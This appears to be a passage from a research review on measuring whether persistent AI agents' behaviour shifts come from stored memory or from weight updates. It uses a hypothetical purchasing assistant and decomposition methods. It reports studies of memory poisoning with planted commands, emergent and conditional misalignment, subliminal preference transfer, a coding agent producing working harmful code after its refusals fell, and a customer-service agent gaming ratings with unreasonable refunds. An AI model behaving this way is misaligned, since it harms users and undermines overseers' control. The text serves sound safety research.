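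Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, also used internal activity, but kept the memory fixed and varied the question. They found that a model's answers alone often did not show when it was relying on misleading memory. An experimenter who counts only the assistant's purchases could therefore miss some of a record's influence.

Dabas and colleagues' results are closer to evidence about the model's aims than a success rate is, because the scenarios often involved a conflict, such as speed against thoroughness. But the memories described the user's preferences, so the model may have been trying to please the user without any change in its own priorities. The scenarios were also a deliberate worst case, since an automated process revised each one over four attempts to maximize the effect in GPT-5.2. The results therefore show that memory can shift such choices,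 but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

### When any change to memory changes the outcome

Editing a note may change the assistant's purchases because the edit changed an important fact, or because the assistant responds to any change in the text. An experimenter can check by comparing an edit that changes the fact with one that changes only the wording.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in simulated robots. The robots' memories were mostly arrays of numbers learned by a neural network, not readable notes, but the logic is the same. In one experiment, a robot had two attempts to choose the correct colour from three or five options, and could read records from the first attempt during the second. Before the second attempt, the researchers altered the records in one of four ways and counted how often the result changed between success and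 failure.

| Change to the stored record | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0% |
| Smallest possible change to the stored numbers | 11.9% |
| Different record with the same colour | 13.1% |
| Different record with another colour | 14.2% |

The robot was clearly sensitive to its memory, but changing the colour had little effect beyond the effect of substituting another record. Averaged over the two tasks, the additional effect was 1.03 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.34 to 4.41. This interval lies within the 7.5 points either side of zero that Luo and colleagues had chosen in advance to count as equivalent, though a small dependence on the colour remains possible.

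The tiny numerical change may not have caused the whole 11.9%, because it went through the same installation procedure as the two substitutions, while the exact copy bypassed that procedure. The task was also a weak test of memory, because the robot saw the colour again in the second attempt and its success rates of 34.0% and 23.5% were close to chance. Some of its decisions did not draw on an intact substituted record. The experiment therefore did not establish that the robot used the stored colour, or show that a better robot would ignore it.

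Luo and colleagues also explain why success rates can hide an agent's sensitivity to changes in its memory. If altering the memory turns b successes into failures and c failures into successes in n paired trials, the net benefit of the original memory is (b − c)/n, while the share of changed outcomes is (b + c)/n. With 20 changes in each direction out of 100 trials, the net benefit is zero, although 40 outcomes have changed. The experimenter should therefore compare the purchasing assistant's results on each order under both memories, as well as the totals.

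A separate test confirmed that the comparison can detect when decisions depend on a fact. A simple scripted program had to remember which drawer contained an object. Records with the wrong drawer changed all 401 of its decisions, and reworded records that kept the correct drawer changed none. For the purchasing assistant, one edit could reword "the company cares most about price", and another of similar length could replace "price" with "safety". If both edits changed about the same number of purchases in no consistent direction, the stated priority would probably not be the cause.

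### Neutralising one record at a time

An experimenter can find the record responsible for a particular decision by running the agent twice from the same point, altering a single record in one of the runs. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *DriftGuard* to identify memories planted by attackers.

The software restores the agent's saved state just before an action. One continuation uses the original memories. In the other, a language model has rewritten one record to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping its useful content. Both continue to the end of the task with the same earlier history, tools and random seed. For the purchasing assistant, the effect of record k would be

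E<sub>k</sub> = Y(W, M) − Y(W, M<sup>(k)</sup>),

where M<sup>(k)</sup> is the same memory with record k neutralised.

Pan and colleagues recorded whether neutralising a record changed the next action, prevented an attack, prevented a rule violation or allowed a failed task to succeed. They repeated each pair three times and took a majority vote on each result. Running separate continuations for every retrieved record takes a lot of computation, so they used the results to train a faster detector.

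A difference between the two continuations can be attributed to the record only if the rewrite changes nothing except the target record, both continuations start from the same state and face the same environment, and neither affects the other. For example, if a supplier changed its prices between the two continuations, the prices could explain why the assistant made different purchases.

Pan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the rewrite removed the suspected mechanism and preserved the harmless content, so their results apply only to records that can be edited this way. The note "this supplier is cheapest, so we use it", for example, combines a fact with a priority, and an editor might not be able to remove one without weakening the other.

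The majority vote can also miss a moderate influence. If neutralising a record changes the next action with probability p in each independent repetition, the chance that a majority of three repetitions will show a change is 3p² − 2p³, which is only 0.216 when p = 0.3. The average difference over many runs would be a better measure of a gradual shift in the assistant's priorities.

In live tests, the software rewrote every record that the trained detector flagged. For one type of attack on one benchmark, the attackers' success rate fell from 46.7% to 5.3% with the agent's weights unchanged, so most of that attack's effect came from the flagged records. But the attackers had planted explicit commands in those records, so the result is evidence about harmful instructions, not about aims an agent developed over time.

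### When several records carry the same change

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that altering one record at a time misses interactions among records. This matters especially when several records make the same point. Suppose either of two notes about saving money is enough to make the purchasing assistant favour cheap suppliers. The results could be:

| Notes present | Cheaper offers chosen in 100 orders |
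|---|---|
| Both | 63 |
| Only the first | 62 |
| Only the second | 62 |
| Neither | 24 |

Removing either note alone changes one purchase, so each seems to have little effect, but removing both changes 39. Testing the notes separately can also overstate their effect. If they worked only in combination, removing either would change all 39 purchases, and adding their separate effects would give 78, twice the real total.

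Dabas and colleagues' experiments suggest that this kind of redundancy can occur in practice. In 21 scenarios about impatience, they varied the share of biased memories while keeping the total number of memories fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's degradation rate was 0.07 with no biased memories, 0.88 when a quarter were biased and 0.89 when all were. An experimenter who started with only biased memories could therefore neutralise three quarters of them and see almost no change in the degradation rate. GPT-5.4 responded more gradually, so redundant records may be harder to detect in some models than in others.

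Persistent agents can easily store the same information in several places. The purchasing assistant's opinion about price might appear in a daily log, in a summary of that log and in its self-description. The experimenter could search the store for records with a similar meaning and neutralise them together, but those records could also contain useful facts that the test orders must then supply.

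The experimenter can also start with neutral notes and restore the original records one at a time. If each record shifts the assistant's choices when restored alone, but removing any one from the full set doesn't change those choices, the records are redundant. Records that shift choices only in combination must be tested in groups. Four retrieved records have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, few enough to test them all. A store of 200 records has far too many, but the experimenter can restore large batches and then divide any batch that brings back the shift.

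## Comparing checkpoints and training on the same experience

Editing stored records changes what the model reads and leaves its weights alone. A checkpoint comparison does the opposite. The experimenter runs the old and the new weights with the same empty memory store, self-description and test orders, so any difference beyond chance must come from the weights. With ∅ standing for an empty memory, the effect is

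Y(W1, ∅) − Y(W0, ∅).

Suppose the company upgraded the purchasing assistant's model in month four and then trained an adapter on the assistant's logs. Both changes belong to W, so the experimenter tests the new model with and without the adapter.

| Weights, all with an empty memory | Cheaper offers chosen in 100 orders |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20 |
| New model, adapter detached | 26 |
| New model, adapter attached | 48 |

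The upgrade added 6 purchases and the adapter another 22. Detaching works because the usual kind of adapter, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights frozen and adds a separate term to them:

W = W<sub>base</sub> + (α/r)BA.

The rank r of the matrices A and B limits how complex the change can be, and α scales it. Removing the second term restores the base weights exactly. If a developer has merged the two terms into a single file, the experimenter needs a saved copy of the base model to restore those weights.

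Removing the adapter identifies the carrier of the change but not what in the logs produced it, since training on any purchasing records might have made the assistant less careful. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a study of how models pick up hidden preferences in training, uses a stricter standard. It counts a preference as transferred only if the preference is stronger than in both the base model and a control model trained on data without it. For the purchasing assistant, the control would be an adapter trained for just as long on logs from a plant that kept buying from safe suppliers.

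### What checkpoint comparisons have found

Many recent checkpoint comparisons concern emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful material makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports respectively, on 168 prompts from outside those domains, with eight answers to each. The models gave misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of cases. The study also measured how training had changed the probability of a fixed misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. In a validation set, this relative probability rose in nine of ten pairs for each model, though the medical model had generated the answers. A measure like this can detect a shift too small to change what the model writes.

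Training data doesn't have to be harmful to make a model misaligned. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own setting, but the models carried the behaviour into settings where it was wrong. On test questions about gender equality, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% after it. Training an agent on its logs could therefore change the agent even if someone had read the logs first and found nothing objectionable.

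A single score can hide what kind of change occurred. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of eight models across 13 training datasets, measuring eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. The study also tracked capability, coherence and refusals, because a model that has become worse at understanding questions can look misaligned. For example, a purchasing assistant might buy from unsafe suppliers because it misreads its orders after training.

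### Changes that an empty memory hides

An experimenter who compares checkpoints only with an empty memory will miss any weight change that affects behavior only when the model reads certain text. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced such changes in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by training them on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and computer code with security flaws. On standard questions without a system prompt, the average rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture. When the researchers added a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% flawed code.

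The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training can hide this kind of change without removing it. After training models on flawed code alone, Dubiński and colleagues trained them again on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers to prompts with cues from code. A company that retrained its assistant and tested it only with an empty memory might wrongly conclude that the change was gone.

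Persistent agents seem particularly exposed to this problem because, if the company trains an adapter on the assistant's logs and keeps those logs in the memory store, ordinary retrieval puts text resembling the training data into the context. The empty-memory test removes the cues that might bring out the change. Running both checkpoints with several of the agent's real memories would expose some of these cases, but it requires the crossed design described in the next section. However many memories are tested, a change could still go undetected if none of them contains its cue.

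### Safety decline through weights and through memory

Shao and colleagues' study of self-improving agents, which reported the fall in refusals described earlier, examined both memory and weights. To study the weights, they compared models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between proposing coding problems and solving them. In another, AgentGen, a model creates environments and planning tasks for training an agent. Safety scores declined in every model tested, including models with 7, 14 and 70 billion parameters, even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers also repeated the Absolute-Zero training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and found a gradual downward trend in safety. A short round of safety training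 afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its rate before self-training.

To test the effect of memory, they used a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through real programming problems three times and extracted strategies from its attempts. The researchers put these strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful programs. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When they added an instruction to treat the memories only as references and to decide independently, the refusal rate rose to 66.9% and the share with working harmful code fell to 13.1%.

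The researchers compared the agent with these strategies in its context to the same agent with no strategies. Neutral text of the same length might also have lowered refusals somewhat, as it did in the previous section's experiments on altered records.

The two routes also differed in how behaviour changed over time. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent with a growing memory behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then deteriorated abruptly around round 60. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. There is little evidence that a gradual decline generally indicates changed weights and a sudden one indicates memory. The contrast comes from two training runs and one simulated job, which used different models and measures. An adapter trained once a month could also change an agent's behaviour suddenly.

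Shao and colleagues show that self-training and stored memories can each reduce safety, but not how much each would contribute in one agent, because they trained the weights of some models and gave memories to others. Some of the self-trained models and the memory-using agent took the same test of harmful coding requests, but they differed in size, starting safety and experience. Measuring each contribution would require giving one agent both the self-training and the stored strategies, then testing it with each removed in turn. The scores also measure refusals and safe conduct, which are only indirect evidence of an agent's aims.

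### Agents that write experience into their weights

Several systems from 2026 train an adapter on the agent's experience as it works. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, describe one called TMEM. When the text in its context reaches a limit, such as 4,096 tokens, the agent writes question-and-answer pairs about what has happened. The software trains an adapter on these pairs for five passes, then clears the text. If Δ<sub>t</sub> is the adapter at step t, the agent's next action comes from

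a<sub>t</sub> ~ π<sub>θ₀+Δ<sub>t</sub></sub>(· | q, h<sub>t</sub>, m<sub>t</sub>),

where π is the model's probability distribution over actions, θ₀ its original weights, q the task, h<sub>t</sub> the recent history and m<sub>t</sub> any text memory. TMEM carries no text memory forward, so m<sub>t</sub> is empty and everything the agent retains from before the last clearing is in Δ<sub>t</sub>.

On a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, TMEM with the Qwen3-4B model scored 41.24 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 36.45 for the better of two systems with text memory and 5.30 for the model without memory. The benchmark questions are about facts, but the agent is also instructed to write pairs that record preferences, plans and lessons for future interactions. If the purchasing assistant wrote "What matters most to this company? Price", TMEM would train that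 answer into the adapter and delete the conversation it came from. If the adapter were saved after every update, testing the checkpoints in order could show when the assistant's choices began to shift.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, keep text records and an adapter side by side, and run a test before withdrawing any records from retrieval. After training, the software compares two versions of the agent on reserved questions for each skill. The first has the updated weights and no retrieved experience, and scores A<sup>W</sup>. The second has the base weights with retrieval, and scores A<sup>M</sup>. The software withdraws a skill's records only if the skill contributed valid training examples and

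A<sup>W</sup> − A<sup>M</sup> ≥ δ and A<sup>W</sup> > α,

where δ is the required margin, which can be slightly negative, and α is a minimum score.

In a test on questions that require combining several facts, three of five skills passed the check, and the software withdrew 331 of 600 records. The agent scored 70.9 on new questions, compared with 71.1 when it kept every record. The score fell to 66.8 when the software skipped the check and withdrew nearly all the records straight after training. So training on a record does not guarantee that the weights can replace it.

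Passing this check shows that the updated model can perform about as well without the records. It doesn't show that the adapter learned what the records contained, because the two versions differ in both weights and memory and could reach similar scores in different ways. ENGRAM also complicates adapter removal because its software selects an approved configuration for each skill, so two test orders given to the same agent could run on different weights. The experimenter would have to record which configuration handled each order.

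Some experience transfers badly into weights. In *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution*, Ji, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about tables using software tools. The model called the tools correctly 96.5% of the time, but only 54.0% of the time after the researchers renamed them. Their system, COVE, therefore keeps changeable details such as tool names in editable memory and trains only more stable knowledge into the weights. With rewards designed to discourage memorising such details, the model called the renamed tools correctly 92.5% of the time. In a checkpoint comparison, the test environment should use the same tool names as the agent's normal work, or a learned habit may fail to appear only because the names differ.

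All three systems were built to improve task performance, and their tests measured factual knowledge and skills. None of the tests measured whether an agent's priorities moved into its adapter.

### The unload test

An unload test checks whether goal-directed behaviour survives when the text that taught it is gone. For the purchasing assistant, the experimenter would proceed in four steps:

1. Measure its choices with the relevant notes and conversations in the context.
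2. Clear the context and prevent the software from retrieving those notes.
3. Repeat the test orders.
4. Detach the adapter and repeat them once more.

If the assistant chose 60 cheap offers in the first test, 52 without the text and 21 with the adapter removed as well, the text accounted for 8 of those choices and the adapter for 31 of the remaining 52. Without the fourth step, the experimenter could mistake a tendency the base model always had for one the adapter produced.

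*Memory Depth, Not Memory Access* (Han, 2026) introduces a version of this test called the loop-drift protocol. Each run had ten invented users, each with a stream of 200 events. Some events stated the user's lasting goals and preferences. Others were distractions, temporary requests for the opposite, conflicting information, material from a similar user, or factual notes. Which continuation of a text the model then favoured showed whether it remembered a fact or still followed the user's goal. Finally, the software cleared the working context and repeated the questions about goals.

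Han compared a conventional retrieval system with two ways of training an adapter. The retrieval system searched all the events and supplied the three most similar to the question, and it kept its index when the context was cleared. One adapter method trained on every event. The other, called EVAF, trained only on events that passed a filter,

g = σ(k<sub>s</sub>(s − τ<sub>s</sub>)) · σ(k<sub>v</sub>(v − τ<sub>v</sub>)),

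where s measures how unexpected the model found the event and v how closely it resembled the user's lasting goals and preferences. The function σ turns each part into a number between 0 and 1, k<sub>s</sub> and k<sub>v</sub> set how sharply it rises, and τ<sub>s</sub> and τ<sub>v</sub> are thresholds. An event passed if g was above 0.5. The results, averaged over four runs with each of two small models, were:

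| Model and method | Recent facts | Goal, before unloading | Goal, after unloading | Adapter updates per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, retrieval | 0.973 | 0.396 | 0.394 | 0 |
| TinyLlama, every event | 0.685 | 0.623 | 0.575 | 200 |
| TinyLlama, EVAF | 0.483 | 0.833 | 0.812 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, retrieval | 0.956 | 0.398 | 0.394 | 0 |
| GPT-2, every event | 0.733 | 0.642 | 0.650 | 200 |
| GPT-2, EVAF | 0.463 | 0.904 | 0.900 | 2.4 |

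Clearing the context lowered EVAF's goal scores by only 0.021 and 0.004, so text in the context contributed very little to them. Retrieval scored best on facts, but its goal scores were below 0.5, which Han treats as chance. It may have returned the temporary requests that opposed the goals, or the two models may have been biased towards the wrong continuations from the start. Scores for the same models with neither retrieval nor an adapter would distinguish these explanations, but the main results don't include those scores.

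To test whether the choice of events mattered, Han also trained adapters on the same number of randomly selected events. With GPT-2, EVAF scored 0.763 after unloading and random selection scored 0.619. With TinyLlama, the two were almost equal. With the larger Mistral-7B, random selection scored much higher, 0.681 against 0.312. Han attributes the reversal to overtraining on each batch of events, because EVAF recovered with fewer training steps.

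Han's experiment is unusually close to the question of lasting aims, since it measures goals and removes the text that stated them. But the filter already had each user's goals, so the adapter learned aims the designer had chosen. The effect on reworded questions was also weak with TinyLlama and absent with GPT-2, and a shift that depends on the original wording does not count as a value change in the sense used here. The same EVAF procedure with TinyLlama scored 0.833 on goals in the main experiment and 0.627 in a later one with new events and questions, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

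### The same experience as context and as training data

The unload test examines an agent that has already learned. A matched-experience experiment controls the learning itself. The experimenter takes one body of material E, such as 50 of the purchasing assistant's logs, and gives it to two copies of the original model. The first copy reads E in its context. The second trains on E and takes the test with nothing in its context. If W<sub>E</sub> stands for the weights after training, the two effects are

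Y(W0, E) − Y(W0, ∅) and Y(W<sub>E</sub>, ∅) − Y(W0, ∅).

Theory gives some reason to expect the effects to be similar. *Learning without training* (2025) derives a temporary weight change that would affect the model's output in the same way as a given context. Its experiment compared this change with actual training on the same input-output pairs. Both reduced the model's errors in a similar way, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. However, a model's real weights do not change when it is only reading.

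With large pretrained models and more varied material, reading information in context and training on it produce different results. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information in context or through training, then tested conclusions that the material implied but did not state. Models usually applied the information more flexibly when they read it in context. Training worked better when the researchers had a model draw inferences from the material in context and added these to the training data. An agent that trains on its own reflections as well as its raw logs might therefore generalise further from the same events.

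**Emergent misalignment** was first found through fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues recount that after Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Afonin and colleagues later reported that narrow examples in the context can also make a model broadly misaligned.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the effects of training and context in four models, using the same 2,000 user prompts. One version of each model was trained on insecure code, a second had a system prompt telling it to act evil, and a third had eight examples of evil answers in its context. Another model scored how harmful each response was, from 0 to 100. They also used the base model's internal activations to measure how far each prompt was from the insecure-code training data,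 and correlated this distance with the harm scores.

| Version | Average harm score | Average correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on insecure code | 27.68 | −0.745 |
| Told to act evil | 49.94 | −0.082 |
| Eight evil examples in context | 17.46 | +0.429 |

The trained models were most harmful on prompts that resembled their training data, while the other versions showed no consistent pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that training does not simply give a model an evil character. A shift concentrated near the training material could also suggest to an experimenter that the weights carry the change, but not dependably. In one of the four models, Olmo 3.1, the instruction to act evil produced a correlation of −0.663, about the same as the −0.645 after training.

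The eight examples were evil answers to general questions and the training data was insecure code, so this was not a matched-experience test. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that format matters too. The researchers rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the meaning. Training on the rewritten versions produced on average 52.5% less misalignment. An experimenter who puts logs in the context as a conversation, but trains on them as question-and-answer pairs, could therefore mistake an effect of format for an effect of route.

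In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model acquires a preference from data that never mentions it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A teacher model receives an instruction, such as to love owls, and then continues sequences of numbers. A student that starts from the same base model trains only on those numbers. The student may then name the owl more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

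The matching context test would show the untrained student the same number sequences and ask the same question. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* reports that a single number in the prompt, 087, made a model more likely to favour owls. The researchers chose 087 because its probability rose when they prompted the model to say "owl". Numbers in the context can therefore shift a preference, but this experiment used one specially selected number rather than thousands of sequences that a teacher happened to write.

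Replications of the training route have given mixed results. *Subliminal Steering* found meaningful transfer from instructed teachers in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found transfer for more animals than earlier work had, but only under certain conditions. A preference for cats transferred best with a rank-8 adapter and a preference for eagles with a rank-64 adapter, and neither transferred when the researchers trained all the weights. Rank also affects how fast an adapter learns and how much data it needs, so other training settings might restore the effect.

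The transferred preference also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named a wolf in 8.9% of answers. After training with a rank-32 adapter and its default system prompt, it named a wolf in 50.4% of answers with that same prompt, 19.9% with a prompt calling it ChatGPT, and 12.9% with an empty prompt. Nief and colleagues then switched adapters on and off for individual words. For cats and eagles, an adapter active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt produced most of the effect, and one active everywhere else produced almost none. An experimenter who replaced a persistent agent's self-description with an empty prompt to test the weights alone could therefore miss a preference like this, even though the adapter still encoded it.

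### Why equal text is not an equal dose

The same logs in the same format influence the two copies of the model by different amounts. The first copy has every log in its context at each decision. The second sees the logs only during training, perhaps several times, and what it retains depends on the number of passes, the size of each weight update and the rank of the adapter. If training shifts the purchasing assistant's choices by 30 points and reading shifts them by 10, the difference may arise only because the experimenter trained for too long or showed too few logs.

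*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) estimates an exchange rate between the two. Its method changes a model's weights so that the model needs fewer examples in the prompt. With no examples, the changed models did about as well as the original ones with eight. On a set of longer problems, the original model solved 40.8% without help and 67.4% with sixteen worked solutions in its context, while the changed model solved 59.1% without help. The weight change therefore supplied

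(59.1 − 40.8) / (67.4 − 40.8) = 0.69

of the benefit of the sixteen solutions. These exchange rates apply to particular tasks, and nobody has measured one for an agent's priorities.

The strength of training can change the result more than the content does. Han's experiments with Mistral-7B varied the number of training steps per update but kept the filter and the event streams the same. After unloading, the score for following goals was 0.938 with one step and 0.306 with five. Chance is 0.5, so training with five steps moved the model away from the goals. But training with one step also made the model follow goals that belonged to a similar user.

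How the agent writes up its experience also matters. Ren and colleagues gave TMEM the same chat histories in three forms. It scored 10.37 after training on the raw text, 35.44 after training on a summary, and 41.24 after training on question-and-answer pairs. If a study compares an agent that reads its logs with one trained on their raw text, experience could therefore appear to have almost no effect on the weights, even though training on a different write-up would have changed them considerably.

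A better experiment would vary both doses, by showing the assistant 5, 10, 20 or 50 logs and training other copies for various numbers of steps. Some pair of doses should have the same effect on orders like those in the logs, for example 40 cheap purchases out of 100. The experimenter could then compare those two copies on a different kind of decision, such as the choice of a hospital generator described earlier. If only the trained copy favoured the cheap generator, training would have spread the preference further than reading did at those doses.

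One matched pair would not be enough, because effects may not rise steadily with the dose. When Dubiński and colleagues increased the share of flawed code in the training data, the average rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt rose. But on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The pattern held when they trained six models at each of three shares. Comparisons at several doses and on several kinds of decision would show whether the difference between reading and training is stable.

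## Crossing old and new weights with old and new memory

An agent's weights and memory can both change over the same six months, and the new weights may respond to the new memory differently than the old weights would. Comparing checkpoints with an empty memory will miss this difference. The crossed design can detect it because it tests all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new memory.

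### The four combinations

The experimenter builds four copies of the agent from its starting and later weights and memory.

| | Starting memory | Later memory |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Y(W0, M0) | Y(W0, M1) |
| Later weights | Y(W1, M0) | Y(W1, M1) |

All four copies get the same self-description, tools, retrieval method and test orders. Retrieval needs particular care because a company upgrading its language model may also replace the embedding model used for search. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray moved a searchable store from one version of an embedding model to the next. Two language models answered 42.6% of questions correctly with the old search index, 47.5% with half the records converted, and 54.5% with all of them converted. The software gave no sign of a problem when the store was half converted. If the copies with old and new weights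 used different embedding models, some of the apparent effect of the weights would come from the search.

The memory effect is the change that the later memory produces in the original model:

m = Y(W0, M1) − Y(W0, M0).

The weight effect is the change that the later weights produce with the original memory:

w = Y(W1, M0) − Y(W0, M0).

If these two effects simply added up, the current agent would score Y(W0, M0) + m + w. The interaction is the amount by which its real score differs from that sum:

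i = Y(W1, M1) − [Y(W0, M0) + m + w] = Y(W1, M1) − Y(W0, M1) − Y(W1, M0) + Y(W0, M0).

Adding the three together cancels the two mixed combinations and leaves the observed shift:

m + w + i = Y(W1, M1) − Y(W0, M0).

Epidemiologists use the same formula for two exposures that may cause a disease together, as VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction*.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures and a different purchasing assistant from the one in earlier sections. The assistant has six months of new notes and a new adapter trained on its logs. The experimenter records how often it takes the cheaper, less safe offer under each combination of old or new weights and old or new memory.

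| | Starting memory | Later memory |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10% | 30% |
| Later weights | 20% | 70% |

The new memory alone adds 30 − 10 = 20 points, and the new weights alone add 20 − 10 = 10. The interaction is 70 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 30 points, half of the 60-point shift. This could happen if training on the logs had made the model more responsive to notes about savings. Many of Dubiński and colleagues' models behaved somewhat similarly, giving misaligned answers mainly when the prompt resembled their training data.

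Suppose one engineer clears the current agent's new notes, and the rate falls from 70% to 20%. This removes 50 of the 60 points, so the engineer blames memory. Another engineer keeps the notes but restores the old weights, and the rate falls from 70% to 30%. This removes 40 points, so the second engineer blames the weights. Both measurements are correct, but the reductions add up to 90 points because each includes the 30 points that appear only when both changes are present.

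*On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes the same double counting in a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with 35 cases of disease. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to more than 35 because the 21 cases that required both are counted twice.

The company can use the four rates to choose a repair without working out how much of the change came from the weights and how much from the memory. If it can tolerate a rate of 25%, reverting the memory alone is enough, but restoring the weights alone is not. To get back to 10%, it has to do both.

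### Dividing the interaction between weights and memory

An experimenter who still wants one figure for memory and one for weights can get them by switching the components one at a time, but the figures depend on which is switched first.

| Order of switching | Credited to memory | Credited to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, then weights | 20 points | 40 points |
| Weights, then memory | 50 points | 10 points |
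| Average of the two orders | 35 points | 25 points |

Game theorists call the average over all possible orders the Shapley value. With two components, it gives each its separate effect plus half the interaction, here 20 + 15 = 35 and 10 + 15 = 25.

This split weights both orders equally by convention. The four rates give no reason to prefer that weighting to another, and no single switch in the example changes the rate by 35 or 25 points. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) presents the economist Biewen's argument for reporting the interaction separately. Instant coffee requires both powder and water, so it makes little sense to credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever went into the cup last.

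Knowing the real order does not solve the problem. If the notes came first and the training later, crediting memory with 20 points and the weights with 40 would match the dates. But the training had a 40-point effect only because the notes were already there.

### The same arithmetic in demography and economics

Social scientists have long divided differences between groups in this way. One country may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, because people of the same age die more often, or both. *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, traces the method for population rates to a 1955 paper by Kitagawa. Economists usually name their version after Blinder and Oaxaca, who each published on it in 1973. In a later study based on his 1973 work, Oaxaca divided the gap between men's and women's earnings into the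 effects of discrimination and of differences in productivity.

Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, gives a version with three parts. Let X<sub>A</sub> and X<sub>B</sub> be the average characteristics of two groups, such as years of education, and let β<sub>A</sub> and β<sub>B</sub> be what each group earns for those characteristics. The gap in average pay is then

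(X<sub>A</sub> − X<sub>B</sub>)β<sub>B</sub> + X<sub>B</sub>(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>) + (X<sub>A</sub> − X<sub>B</sub>)(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>).

An agent's memory corresponds to X and its weights to β, since the weights determine what the model does with a given record. The last term is the interaction. Jann also gives the formula from the other group's viewpoint, which reverses the sign of the interaction. In the worked example, starting from the current agent gives 50 points for memory, 40 for weights and −30 for the interaction, which again add up to 60. A variant that Jann credits to Reimers uses the average of β<sub>A</sub> and β<sub>B</sub> and splits the interaction equally, as the Shapley value does.

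*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies Kitagawa's version of the method, including the interaction, to changes in how exposed jobs are to AI.

An experimenter who has saved an agent's old and new weights and memories can run every combination of them. A labour economist can't observe the same workers under both groups' pay rules, and so has to estimate the missing combinations with a regression. Any relevant characteristic the economist didn't measure can then look like a difference in pay rules.

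### Why the shares depend on the scale

The interaction makes up half of the shift in percentage points, but less on other scales. Statisticians often convert a rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The four rates in the example become:

| | Starting memory | Later memory |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | −2.197 | −0.847 |
| Later weights | −1.386 | 0.847 |

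The interaction is now 0.847 + 0.847 + 1.386 − 2.197 = 0.88, out of a total shift of 3.04.

| Part of the shift | Percentage points | Share | Log-odds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 20 | 33% | 1.35 | 44% |
| Weights alone | 10 | 17% | 0.81 | 27% |
| Interaction | 30 | 50% | 0.88 | 29% |
| Total | 60 | 100% | 3.04 | 100% |

The agent's behaviour is the same in both calculations, but the rate we would expect if weights and memory did not interact is different. In percentage points, the expected rate is the starting 10% plus 20 points for the new memory and 10 for the new weights, or 40%. In log-odds, adding effects is the same as multiplying odds. The new memory multiplies the odds of a cheap purchase by 3.86 and the new weights multiply them by 2.25, so together they should multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 8.68, giving a rate of about 49%. The actual rate of 70% is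 further above 40% than above 49%, so the interaction looks larger in percentage points.

The averaged split attributes 58% of the shift to memory when measured in percentage points and 59% in log-odds. Other rates could produce a larger difference between the two scales.

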